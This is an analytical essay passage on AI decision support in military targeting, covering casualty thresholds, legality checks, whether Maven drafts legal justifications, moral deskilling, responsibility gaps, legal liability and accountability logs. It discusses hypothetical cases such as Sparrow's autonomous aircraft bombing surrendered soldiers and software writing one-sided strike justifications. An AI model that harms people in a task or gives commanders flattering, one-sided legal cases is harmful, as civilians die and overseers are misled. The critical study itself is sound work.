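Rules about identity are harder to encode than rules about place because the software needs a threshold for certainty. Koch, drawing on the German lawyer Tassilo Singer, suggests that a system could be barred from attacking automatically unless the probability that its target is a combatant exceeds a set value. He notes that military documents already use "possibly" for probabilities under 30 percent, "likely" for 30 to 90 percent and "probable" for over 90 percent. On that scale, 31 percent and 89 percent are both "likely", although an officer would treat them very differently. Koch also sees a moral danger in such thresholds, since one could imply that attacking two civilians in every 100 attacks is acceptable.

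He says that nobody can currently translate proportionality into an algorithm, because it requires weighing values. His legality check can therefore report "no violation found" after checking protected sites, restricted zones and identification thresholds, but it can't report "lawful", because it doesn't assess whether the harm would be excessive. The wording on the screen matters because a tired officer could easily mistake a green tick for a lawyer's approval.

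Koch would begin with assistants that automate the simple rules and leave the complex ones to people. He expects the software to take over more as operators come to trust it. But trust is a poor reason to extend its role, because officers might trust a program completely after it has drawn 10,000 correct circles and still have no evidence of how well it can weigh a family's lives against a store of ammunition.

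Designers must also decide whether the software should warn the officer or stop her. Koch would have the software inform soldiers who choose an unlawful option, and wants operators always to be able to overrule automated decisions. In *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's “Innere Führung”*, Hofstetter and Verbovszky (2023) object to machines that enforce rules. They argue that law leaves people free to break it, whereas a car that won't start until its occupants buckle up is paternalistic.

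The comparison with a seat belt is weak because a seat belt mainly protects its wearer, while a block on bombing schools protects the children inside. A better objection is that the block would sometimes be mistaken, for instance if the list is wrong or if fighters are firing from a protected building. In such cases, an army could let a second, more senior officer lift the block after recording a reason.

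### How a casualty threshold turns a judgement into a lookup

Suppose software applies a cut-off of five expected civilian deaths. Below five, it displays "within limits" and a local commander can approve the strike. At five or above, it sends the case to a general.

One morning the software proposes two targets. The first is a half-empty ammunition store that the enemy hasn't used for weeks, with four expected deaths. The second is a control post that directs rockets at a city every night, with six. The commander can approve the strike on the store within a minute, but the strike on the control post has to wait for the general. Yet four deaths may well be excessive for destroying the store, while six might not be excessive for stopping the rockets. The law requires weighing expected deaths against military advantage, but the threshold is based only on deaths. The commander can still refuse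 to strike the store, but to approve the strike she only has to check that the expected deaths are below five.

A threshold for expected deaths has other problems too. An estimate of four could mean that four people live next door, or that there is a 10 percent chance of a wedding with 40 guests and a 90 percent chance that nobody is there. Koch's forecast would show the difference, but a threshold applied to the average would treat both cases the same. Planners can also stay below the threshold by dividing an attack. If two neighbouring stores have four expected deaths each, a single strike on both would go to the general, but two separate strikes would not. Twenty such separate strikes could be expected to kill 80 civilians without the general reviewing any of the strikes.

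An engineer might try to repair this by including the advantage. The software could score each target's military advantage, *A*, from 0 to 100, and subtract *w* points for each expected civilian death, *C*:

net score = *A* − *wC*.

If the ammunition store scores 30 for advantage and *w* is 5, the result is 30 − 20 = 10, and the software permits the strike. If *w* is 10, the result is 30 − 40 = −10, and it doesn't. Military advantage and civilian lives have no common unit, so the engineers can't measure *w*. Whoever chooses *w* makes the proportionality judgement in advance, for targets they have never seen.

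Defenders of the formula can rightly point out that commanders also compare harm and advantage without a common unit, and do it inconsistently. Software could help by showing a commander that last week she refused a strike with similar harm and a greater advantage. She would then have to find a relevant difference or change her mind. She can also consider facts that the formula cannot include, such as a report that the enemy will move the crates tonight.

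A threshold is safer if the software can use it only to refer a case to a higher authority, not to classify a strike as within limits. The commander would then have to explain in writing why striking the store is worth four lives before she could approve the strike, however low the expected death toll.

### Does Maven draft legal justifications?

Some press coverage of the war with Iran said that Maven evaluates the legal grounds for a strike. The website AI Productivity goes further and says that Maven produces "automated legal justifications under the laws of armed conflict". Its source for this is an unnamed analysis, not an official or a user of the system.

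More detailed accounts don't describe such a function. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) lists three core functions: generating targets, matching them with munitions and assessing the damage. In its outline of the targeting process, a lawyer separately informs the commander about the consequences of various strikes. The article describes Claude as an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other parts but doesn't recommend targets directly. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes Stanley's account of how one system takes users from target to action, and that account doesn't mention a legal opinion either.

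It is still plausible that Maven writes legal memos, since its language models can already answer questions about documents and draft reports, which are similar tasks. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, warns that relying on AI for "target selection or justification" can lead to mistakes even if humans make the final decisions. But its warning is not evidence that Maven writes such memos.

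Defence Secretary Hegseth assured senators that "humans make decisions", as Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Such statements don't settle whether software supports or replaces human judgement, because a human could make every decision after reading a legal case that a machine had written. Lyngaas also reports that the law places no explicit limits on where armies may use AI in the targeting cycle, although experts told him that weighing acceptable civilian harm should never be left to AI. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still setting out what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Congress could ask whether Maven only retrieves the relevant rules, drafts text for a lawyer to rewrite, or states a conclusion about whether a strike is lawful.

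### Why a justification is not a review

A legal adviser who reviews a strike starts with the evidence and may conclude that the strike would be unlawful. Someone told to justify the strike can't reach that conclusion, because their task is only to find reasons that support it. The two documents may still cite the same articles of the same treaty.

Suppose an army proposes 100 strikes, of which 10 would be unlawful. An independent reviewer clears 81 of the 90 lawful strikes and two of the unlawful ones. A strike she clears therefore has a 98 percent chance of being lawful (81 out of 83). A program that drafts justifications on request writes a memo for all 100 strikes. A strike with a memo has a 90 percent chance of being lawful, the same as before the memo was written. Yet the memo makes the file look more thorough, and a commander may read it with less suspicion.

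Like a program, a lawyer who knows what her commander wants can find arguments to justify it, and she may be less candid about their weaknesses than the program would be. But she can also refuse to sign, and she can call an analyst to ask who last saw the building.

Software could still save a legal adviser time without doing her job. It could gather the relevant rules, list what nobody has verified, and leave the conclusion for her to write. After reaching her own view, she could also ask it for the best case against a proposed strike. Trainers could test any such program by giving it files on unlawful strikes and counting how often it confidently defends them.

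### Turning officers' values into requirements

Value-based engineering tries to bring ethics in much earlier, when designers decide what a system must do. Its main standard, IEEE 7000, came out in September 2021. Designers first define the system and the setting where people will use it. They then ask everyone with a stake in the system about its benefits and its effects on people's duties and character. A "value lead" trained in ethics groups the answers under core values and turns them into requirements that engineers can test.

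Hofstetter and Verbovszky applied this method to *Innere Führung*, the German military philosophy that expects soldiers to keep their conscience while on duty. They drew on interviews with ten German officers in 2022. All ten supported using AI, but they wanted realistic training, quality standards and the freedom to decide for themselves whether to use it. The officers agreed less about values, and one general remarked that some people would call it ethical "when we win and the others lose".

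The sample was small and, by the study's own account, not representative. The guiding question for the interviews, how to create a "morally good Smart Comrade" that the forces would willingly use, also assumed much of the answer. Hofstetter is the value lead of GhostPlay, a military AI project funded by a Bundeswehr research centre, and the observatory that published the study belongs to that project.

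The study's worked example is an imaginary "Smart Gepard", an anti-aircraft tank operated by AI instead of its usual crew of three. The core value is human dignity, and one way to respect it is to require that a human authorise fire. A possible screen based on this requirement would show the probability that the target is a legitimate adversary (98.9 percent in the example), a countdown of how long firing would still be useful, and a button for handing the target over to the AI.

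Hofstetter and Verbovszky write that requirements of this kind make the ethics of an AI measurable. Engineers can test whether the countdown is accurate, but an accurate countdown may rush the operator into pressing the button, which would undermine the authorisation it is supposed to support. A better test would measure how many wrongly identified targets operators refuse when they use the screen. The standard leaves room for such a requirement, but somebody has to think of it, and according to the study, priorities should also take account of the manufacturer's justified economic interests.

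Values and circumstances can change after a system enters service. In *A Socio‑Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life‑Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues therefore propose continually feeding operational experience back to developers, designers and rule-makers. In their scenario, a guard commands rapid-fire guns to stop car bombs at the gate of a base, and may misidentify a car or hit a bystander. If guards kept mistaking delivery vans for car bombs, their reports could lead to a different display, a smaller firing zone or a decision to remove the guns. This feedback depends on guards reporting their mistakes, which they may not do if they expect to be punished.

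### Moral skill and practice

Hofstetter and Verbovszky's method includes asking whether a Smart Gepard would make the people who use it more careless. The philosopher Shannon Vallor gave a reason to worry about this in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) and *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Following Aristotle, she holds that people learn good moral judgement the way they learn a craft, by practising it repeatedly in real situations. When machines took over the work of skilled craftsmen, later workers never learned the craft. If machines take over soldiers' moral choices, soldiers may likewise lose their moral skill or never develop it.

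When officers use decision support, a loss of judgement might be hard to see. An officer who has always had a legality check may approve only lawful strikes for years without learning to recognise an unlawful one. She would then be least able to help when the software missed something. One of the German officers hoped that software would help people avoid mistakes that would burden them for life. It might, but an officer could also have a clear conscience because the software's approval had stopped her from thinking about the people near the target.

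Vallor argues that technology can erode moral skills but doesn't measure the effect, and she accepts that technology can also improve them. The Polish doctors who found fewer growths after getting used to AI may have lost some skill at looking, but that doesn't show that people lose moral skill in the same way. Someone who stops working out for herself whether a strike is excessive may still care just as much about civilians.

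One reply is Koch's dilemma training. Airline pilots practise engine failures in simulators, although most will never have one in flight. Peacetime officers rarely approve strikes, so a simulator could give them more hard cases in a week than they would otherwise meet in a career.

But an engine-failure exercise has a known correct response, and a real dilemma may not, so instructors could ask the officer to defend her decision to people who disagree with it instead of giving her a mark. They also have to let her notice the moral problem herself, which is the hardest part. If they announce an exercise in ethics, she knows there is a problem to find, whereas in a real targeting office the only sign may be a bus in the yard. They could hide the problem in a long list of ordinary targets and switch the legality check off for some sessions.

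### Measured effects of ethics training

The best-known field evidence comes from an American infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq. For their training in the winter of 2007–08, seven to eight months into their deployment, the soldiers watched film clips and discussed them with their leaders. Christopher Warner and colleagues, who published the results in *The Lancet* in 2011, compared anonymous surveys of 397 soldiers before the training with surveys of 421 soldiers three months after it.

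The share of soldiers who reported unnecessarily damaging or destroying private property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent. The share willing to report a member of their unit for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent. These are large changes for a short programme. However, the study had no untrained group for comparison, and the soldiers described their own behaviour. They may have learned which answers their leaders wanted, or seen less fighting in the later months. The second possibility matters because the frequency and intensity of combat predicted unethical conduct more strongly than anything else in the study.

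The survey covered soldiers who met civilians face to face and didn't test whether they could judge a target on a screen. An army could study that by giving the training to a randomly chosen half of its targeting staff and comparing the two halves in an exercise.

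## Who bears responsibility, and how people come to refuse it

Training may make soldiers more willing to report a comrade, but admitting one's own mistake is harder. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls having to do this as an American platoon leader in Afghanistan in August 2009. His Rangers were twenty hours into a firefight when radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

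It isn't obvious that Ramos deserved blame, since all his sources agreed. But accepting responsibility means being ready to answer for an outcome, which a person can do without having done wrong. Ramos could ask his snipers what they had seen, but an officer who relied on software may have nobody to ask. Some philosophers think that when such software goes wrong, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for the result.

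### The responsibility gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. People ordinarily blame the operator for what a machine does if it works as specified, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. On this account, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the manual, which explains what to expect from the machine. For example, if a candle burns down a house, whoever lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

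Machines that learn after leaving the factory don't fit this rule. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings, and nobody in the building chose it either. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap. This is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, because a machine's behaviour came between what people did and what resulted.

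In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the idea to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned buyers that this could happen, and they can't predict everything that a machine that learns will do. The commander sent the aircraft but didn't choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, so armies shouldn't use weapons that typically leave nobody answerable, though he accepts that individual accidents will happen.

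Requiring a person to approve each attack only partly avoids Sparrow's problem. He describes a fighter pilot whose screen shows icons that an AI system has marked as friend or foe. If the pilot fires on a wrongly marked aircraft, it is still unclear who should answer for the marking.

The argument is strongest for behaviour that nobody could foresee, but the errors that matter most for decision support are usually more ordinary. Anyone who has kept a large database knows that some entries will be outdated, even if nobody could say which buildings would be affected. When such an error leads to harm, many people could have prevented it, and each can blame someone else.

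### Answering for the decision to deploy

Several philosophers reply that commanders are responsible because they chose to use the system. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Children may be almost competent enough to fight, but this doesn't excuse the adults who arm them, because it is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who isn't fit for it. Johannes Himmelreich likewise argues that commanders have enough control over autonomous weapons to be responsible for the harm they do.

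The comparison works best when the commander knows that the system isn't competent. Someone who arms a ten-year-old knows that the child isn't competent, but testers may have reported to the commander that the software is excellent.

Simpson and Müller accept that a smaller gap remains, in which nobody is to blame. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a bridge, the engineer may have done nothing wrong, because a bridge only has to withstand certain conditions. Simpson and Müller call the required reliability a tolerance level. One failure often isn't enough to show whether a product meets it. If regulators accept that a malaria drug will cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, a single hallucinating patient doesn't show whether the drug meets that standard. Similarly, if an army accepts one wrong recommendation in 100, the strike on the school may be within the permitted error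 rate. The people who chose that rate would then have to justify it to the parents, who had no say in it. For this reason, among others, Simpson and Müller conclude that governments have a duty to regulate these weapons.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous machines do. They call this a "blank check" and see it as a burden of high office. The parents would at least know whom to question. But a minister's promise to resign or accept punishment can't make her at fault for a strike she had no influence over. Punishing her for such a strike may satisfy the public while the people who chose the threshold carry on.

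A commander accepts responsibility for something more definite when she authorises particular actions for a particular future situation. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) examines such "advance control directives" for operations too fast or too slow for ordinary human decisions. A commander who issues a directive to shoot down missiles that approach a ship on the open sea has made a judgement about those missiles, which she would not have done by giving open-ended authorisation.

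The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that accountability gaps matter only if they are larger than the ones armies already have, since human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake without committing a crime. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that nobody should treat the existing gap as inevitable or assume that the two kinds of gap are directly comparable. Heller's comparison is a useful answer to people who assume that someone is always to blame when humans do the fighting, but it does not justify leaving a gap open if better records or clearer duties could close it.

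### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give two conditions, tracking and tracing, that any system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

*Tracking* means that the system, which includes the operators as well as the software, responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people behind it. To pass this test, the database, the model and the officer must together register a depot if the building is one, and must register any children inside and stop the strike. In the depot example the screen displays "depot" in both cases, so the system fails. It fails even when the building is a depot, because it is right only by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf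 photographs.

*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and realises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be the last to act. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because they earlier chose to drink and drive.

A responsibility gap can arise even if everyone means well. Programmers may know a system's limits but assume that commanders will judge when to use it. The commanders may accept that this is their job but overestimate the system. Nobody then has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that the tracing condition requires.

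Neither condition requires a human to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. This part of the account suits people who favour rules and testing, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that existing targeting procedures are enough, because commanders may not understand the technology. An attack under human control can still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions, which is part of why she is guilty.

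Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing is meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm. The condition looks easy to satisfy because one person is enough, but that person might be an engineer in another city who knows about a flaw and expects blame for it, yet cannot stop a launch. An army could test this by naming the person and asking what they could have stopped.

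### Where an honest mistake falls in law

Criminal liability depends on an individual's state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires an intentional attack on them, and a mistake of fact can rule out that intent. An officer who attacks a school that she sincerely believes is a depot doesn't commit this crime, even if she was careless. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as well as intent, but judges at the International Criminal Court have generally required more than recklessness. The United States hasn't joined that court, but its military code makes neglect of duty an offence.

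| What the officer did before approving the strike | Attacking civilians as a war crime | Breach of the law of war by the state |
|---|---|---|
| Made all feasible checks and was still wrong | No | Probably not |
| Believed the label without making feasible checks | No, but her own army may discipline or charge her | Yes, for failing to verify |
| Suspected a school and approved anyway | Disputed, because courts differ on recklessness | Yes |
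| Knew that it was only a school | Yes | Yes |

Most mistakes based on AI advice would belong in the first two rows.

Command responsibility holds commanders criminally liable for foreseeable violations by their subordinates, even if they didn't share the subordinate's guilty state of mind. Jenks and Roff (2022) argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that AI will force this doctrine to change. The doctrine normally applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. If the officer who approved the strike made an honest mistake, there is no crime for her superior to be held responsible for, and the software isn't a subordinate. But a general who learns that the targeting list contains outdated entries, and keeps using it without correcting it, can't easily describe the next strike on a school as an honest mistake.

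US policy adds a principle that Defense Department personnel remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* observes that this principle and its explanation seem to tolerate less uncertainty in decisions involving AI than the law tolerates in purely human ones, while the standard for judging commanders stays the same.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if nobody identifies a guilty individual. Protocol I requires a party that violates its rules to pay compensation where the case demands it. Because this duty depends on a violation, a state may have no legal duty to pay for a strike that results from a mistake made despite due care. Enforcement is also weak. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those who died on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting liability, and no court ruled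 on whether the crew that shot the plane down had done wrong.

### Developers and contractors

Some of those families had also sued the companies that helped build the Aegis combat system. An American appeals court rejected their case, *Koohi v. United States*, in 1992, holding that US law barred claims over combat activities in wartime, including claims against the companies. In a separate 1988 case, the Supreme Court decided that a military contractor can escape liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Relatives of foreigners killed in a strike are therefore unlikely to win damages from a software company in an American court.

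In Sparrow's moral version of the disclosure rule, if makers explain a system's limits to those who buy or deploy it, responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. This is reasonable as long as the explanation reaches the users. A contract may state that the government is responsible for keeping data current, but a purchasing official reads that contract, not the targeting officer looking at the screen. Staff reportedly misunderstood who had this responsibility before the Minab strike.

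Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest a fairer division of responsibility. Users have a duty to check, before they depend on a system, whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible without undue difficulty. For Maven, this could mean a notice beside each label stating that the software hasn't verified the database entry. A company that omitted such a notice while advertising its product as a safeguard against error would have a weak moral defence, whatever the terms of its contract.

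### Refusing responsibility before, during and after

People also refuse responsibility that is fairly theirs. A commander can do this in advance by ordering her staff to strike anything the software scores above 90 percent and treating the results as the software's choices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. A frigate captain who switches on missile defences also delegates, but he expects to answer for the result.

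An officer can refuse responsibility by signing an approval without checking what she is approving. The record then shows a judgement that nobody made. An officer who wants to check but has neither the time nor the data is in a different position, although her signature looks the same in the record.

Afterwards, the officer may refuse responsibility by saying "the system said it was a depot". This may be a fair explanation if she had good reason to trust the label, but it is an evasion if she had seen the bus. Pfaff warns that because software will sometimes leave nobody accountable, people will have an incentive to blame it even when a human is at fault. He compares this to a workplace where the starting time eventually disappears because nobody enforces it, and he fears that the rules of war could decay in the same way.

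Koch holds that refusing useful technology can itself be irresponsible. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) adds that a commander might refuse it for moral safety, knowingly choosing a less discriminating human process and accepting the avoidable harm.

### The psychology of feeling less responsible

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in the mid-2000s that a weapon's interface can act as a "moral buffer". It distances operators from the people they harm, and they may come to see the computer as the one making the decision. She drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, which tested how distance from a victim affects obedience, but not how targeting software does. When the victim was in another room, 65 percent of participants gave him what they believed was the maximum electric shock, but only 30 percent did so when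 they had to press his hand onto the shock plate.

How responsible people feel for a strike may depend less on their physical distance from it than on what they see on screen. Pfaff notes that a large number of drone operators quit in 2015, some because of horrors for which they felt responsible. They had watched their targets for long periods and then seen the aftermath. An officer who approves a list of labelled buildings may be closer to the battlefield but see nobody.

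The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people avoid condemning themselves for acts they would normally think wrong, such as shifting responsibility to an authority or spreading it across a group. In a 1975 experiment, he and two colleagues asked students to punish other people's poor decisions with electric shocks, which nobody received. Students who believed the shock would be the average of three people's choices set higher levels than students who believed they alone determined it. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander who each sign off on the same strike could likewise feel less responsible, and a software recommendation adds one more apparent participant.

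Emilie Caspar and colleagues measured the effect of orders less directly. People tend to perceive the time between a voluntary action and its result as shorter than it is, so researchers use estimates of that time as a sign of how much control a person feels. In a 2016 study, participants could press a key to give another person a painful shock or take some of that person's money, and a tone followed each press. Participants judged the time between the press and the tone to be longer when the experimenter told them which key to press than when they chose freely. Their brains also responded less strongly to the tone when they were following orders.

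In 2020 Caspar and colleagues compared civilians with members of the Belgian forces. Junior cadets and privates showed signs of a weaker sense of agency even when they could choose freely, while senior cadets, who were close to becoming officers, did not. Officer training may therefore strengthen the feeling of responsibility. But the researchers compared different people at one point in time, and those who stayed long enough to become senior cadets may have differed from the others from the start.

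A recommendation isn't an order, but it may feel like one if commanders expect the list to be finished by noon. None of these experiments tested the effect of that time pressure, and a weaker sense of agency in a laboratory doesn't prove that an officer will check recommendations less carefully.

### Measuring a person's contribution

The engineers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer have tried to calculate how much a person contributes to a decision made with software. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure causal responsibility, which is a person's share in producing an outcome, and not blame. For a system that sorts cases into two groups, the formula is

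Resp(X) = H(X | Y) / H(X).

X is the person's action and Y is the system's recommendation. H(X) is the entropy of the action, a measure of how uncertain an observer would be about it. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the recommendation. The result is the share of uncertainty that the system's information doesn't remove. (Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, also print an expanded version with a slip in it; the correct expansion is [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X).)

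Suppose the software recommends striking half the buildings it assesses and sparing the other half. If the officer always follows it, an observer who knows the recommendation knows what she will do, and her score is 0. If she follows 90 percent of both kinds of recommendation, H(X) is 1 bit and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so her score is about 0.47. If her actions have no connection with the recommendations, it is 1.

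The measure shows whether a person's actions depend on something other than the recommendation, but not whether that something is a reason. An officer who reversed one recommendation in ten because she had found mistakes would also score 0.47, as would an officer who rolled a ten-sided die and reversed the recommendation whenever it showed a one. An officer who always did the opposite of what the software recommended would score 0, since her actions would be perfectly predictable.

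The score also depends on which cases the investigator counts. In the earlier example, the software lists 30 of a town's 4,000 buildings as targets. Suppose the officer approves 27 of them and strikes nothing else. If the investigator counts only the listed buildings, the officer scores 1, because the recommendation is always "strike" and so doesn't help to predict her three refusals. If he counts all 4,000, she scores about 0.06. The lower figure better reflects how much the software had determined before she saw the list.

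Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students who played factory inspectors. The students judged whether rectangles came from a long or a short group, with help from a red or green light. One version of the light was right 87 percent of the time and the other 69 percent. Students whose own task was hard would have had a responsibility score of 12 percent if they had made the best use of the more accurate light. They scored 46 percent because they trusted themselves too much, and they would have done better at the task by following the light. An army that tried to maximise this score could therefore make worse decisions.

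The students' feelings largely matched their real contribution. They also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a human using the system "remains responsible" for the classification. The average rating was 5.9 for the less accurate light. For the accurate light, it was 5.0 among students with the easy task and 4.3 among those with the hard task. Better software may weaken people's sense of responsibility without anyone behaving badly, because people notice that they are adding less.

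The result depends on the designers' priorities. Douer and Meyer calculated that if designers set the accurate light to miss almost no defective items, which would mean false alarms on 65 percent of good ones, the best score for the weaker inspectors would rise from 12 to 73 percent. Software tuned never to miss a depot would also leave more for an officer to decide, even if she is worse than the software at reading images. Douer and Meyer assume that people know exactly how good they and the system are, that neither changes, and that time doesn't matter. They call their model an initial step, and it would be a poor basis for deciding whom to punish.

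### Names, logs and protection for people who say no

An army can require a named person to approve each strike. Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors if they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, but not if they had to answer for their response time. An earlier study of airline pilots found that imposing accountability made no difference, although pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more. Requiring a named officer's approval may therefore achieve little if she knows that her commander counts only strikes per day.

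If the form names only the last person to sign, it also creates a moral crumple zone. Pfaff wants to spread responsibility among acquisition officials, designers, manufacturers, commanders and operators. Bandura's experiment suggests this is risky, because people who share one decision may each feel less responsible for it. Giving each person a separate task avoids the problem. One official could answer for the age of the database entries, another for the confidence threshold and a general for the number of targets per day. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024), a policy brief, similarly treats each person, decision and technology on the way to an attack as a point where accountability can apply or fail.

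Decision logs would help to distinguish the ways people refuse responsibility. A useful log would record what the screen showed at the time, which images the officer opened and the reason she gave. It could show that she approved 40 targets in ten minutes, or that nobody had given her the image of the football pitch. It can't show what she was thinking, and busy staff will paste in a standard sentence if they can. The rules should require a reason for approving a target as well as for rejecting one, or the log will make rubber-stamping worse.

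An officer who rejects a recommendation to attack a building takes a personal risk. If the building turns out to hold rockets, the log will show that she overruled a correct recommendation. If she accepts a bad recommendation, she can at least say that she followed the software. In a 2021 study, Kevin Tobia and colleagues found a similar imbalance in how about 2,000 American adults judged doctors who had harmed a patient. Accepting an AI system's advice to give standard treatment made a doctor look more reasonable, but rejecting its advice to give unusual treatment had no similar effect.

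Armies could borrow from aviation, where American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run programme can usually avoid a penalty. An officer who gave an honest reason for refusing a target should have similar protection, even if she was mistaken. The protection shouldn't cover someone who refuses everything to avoid blame, so reviewers would need to judge a sample of both refusals and approvals by what the officer knew and could have checked at the time. The reviewers shouldn't work for the commander who set the pace of decisions, since they may find from the logs that the pace was the problem.
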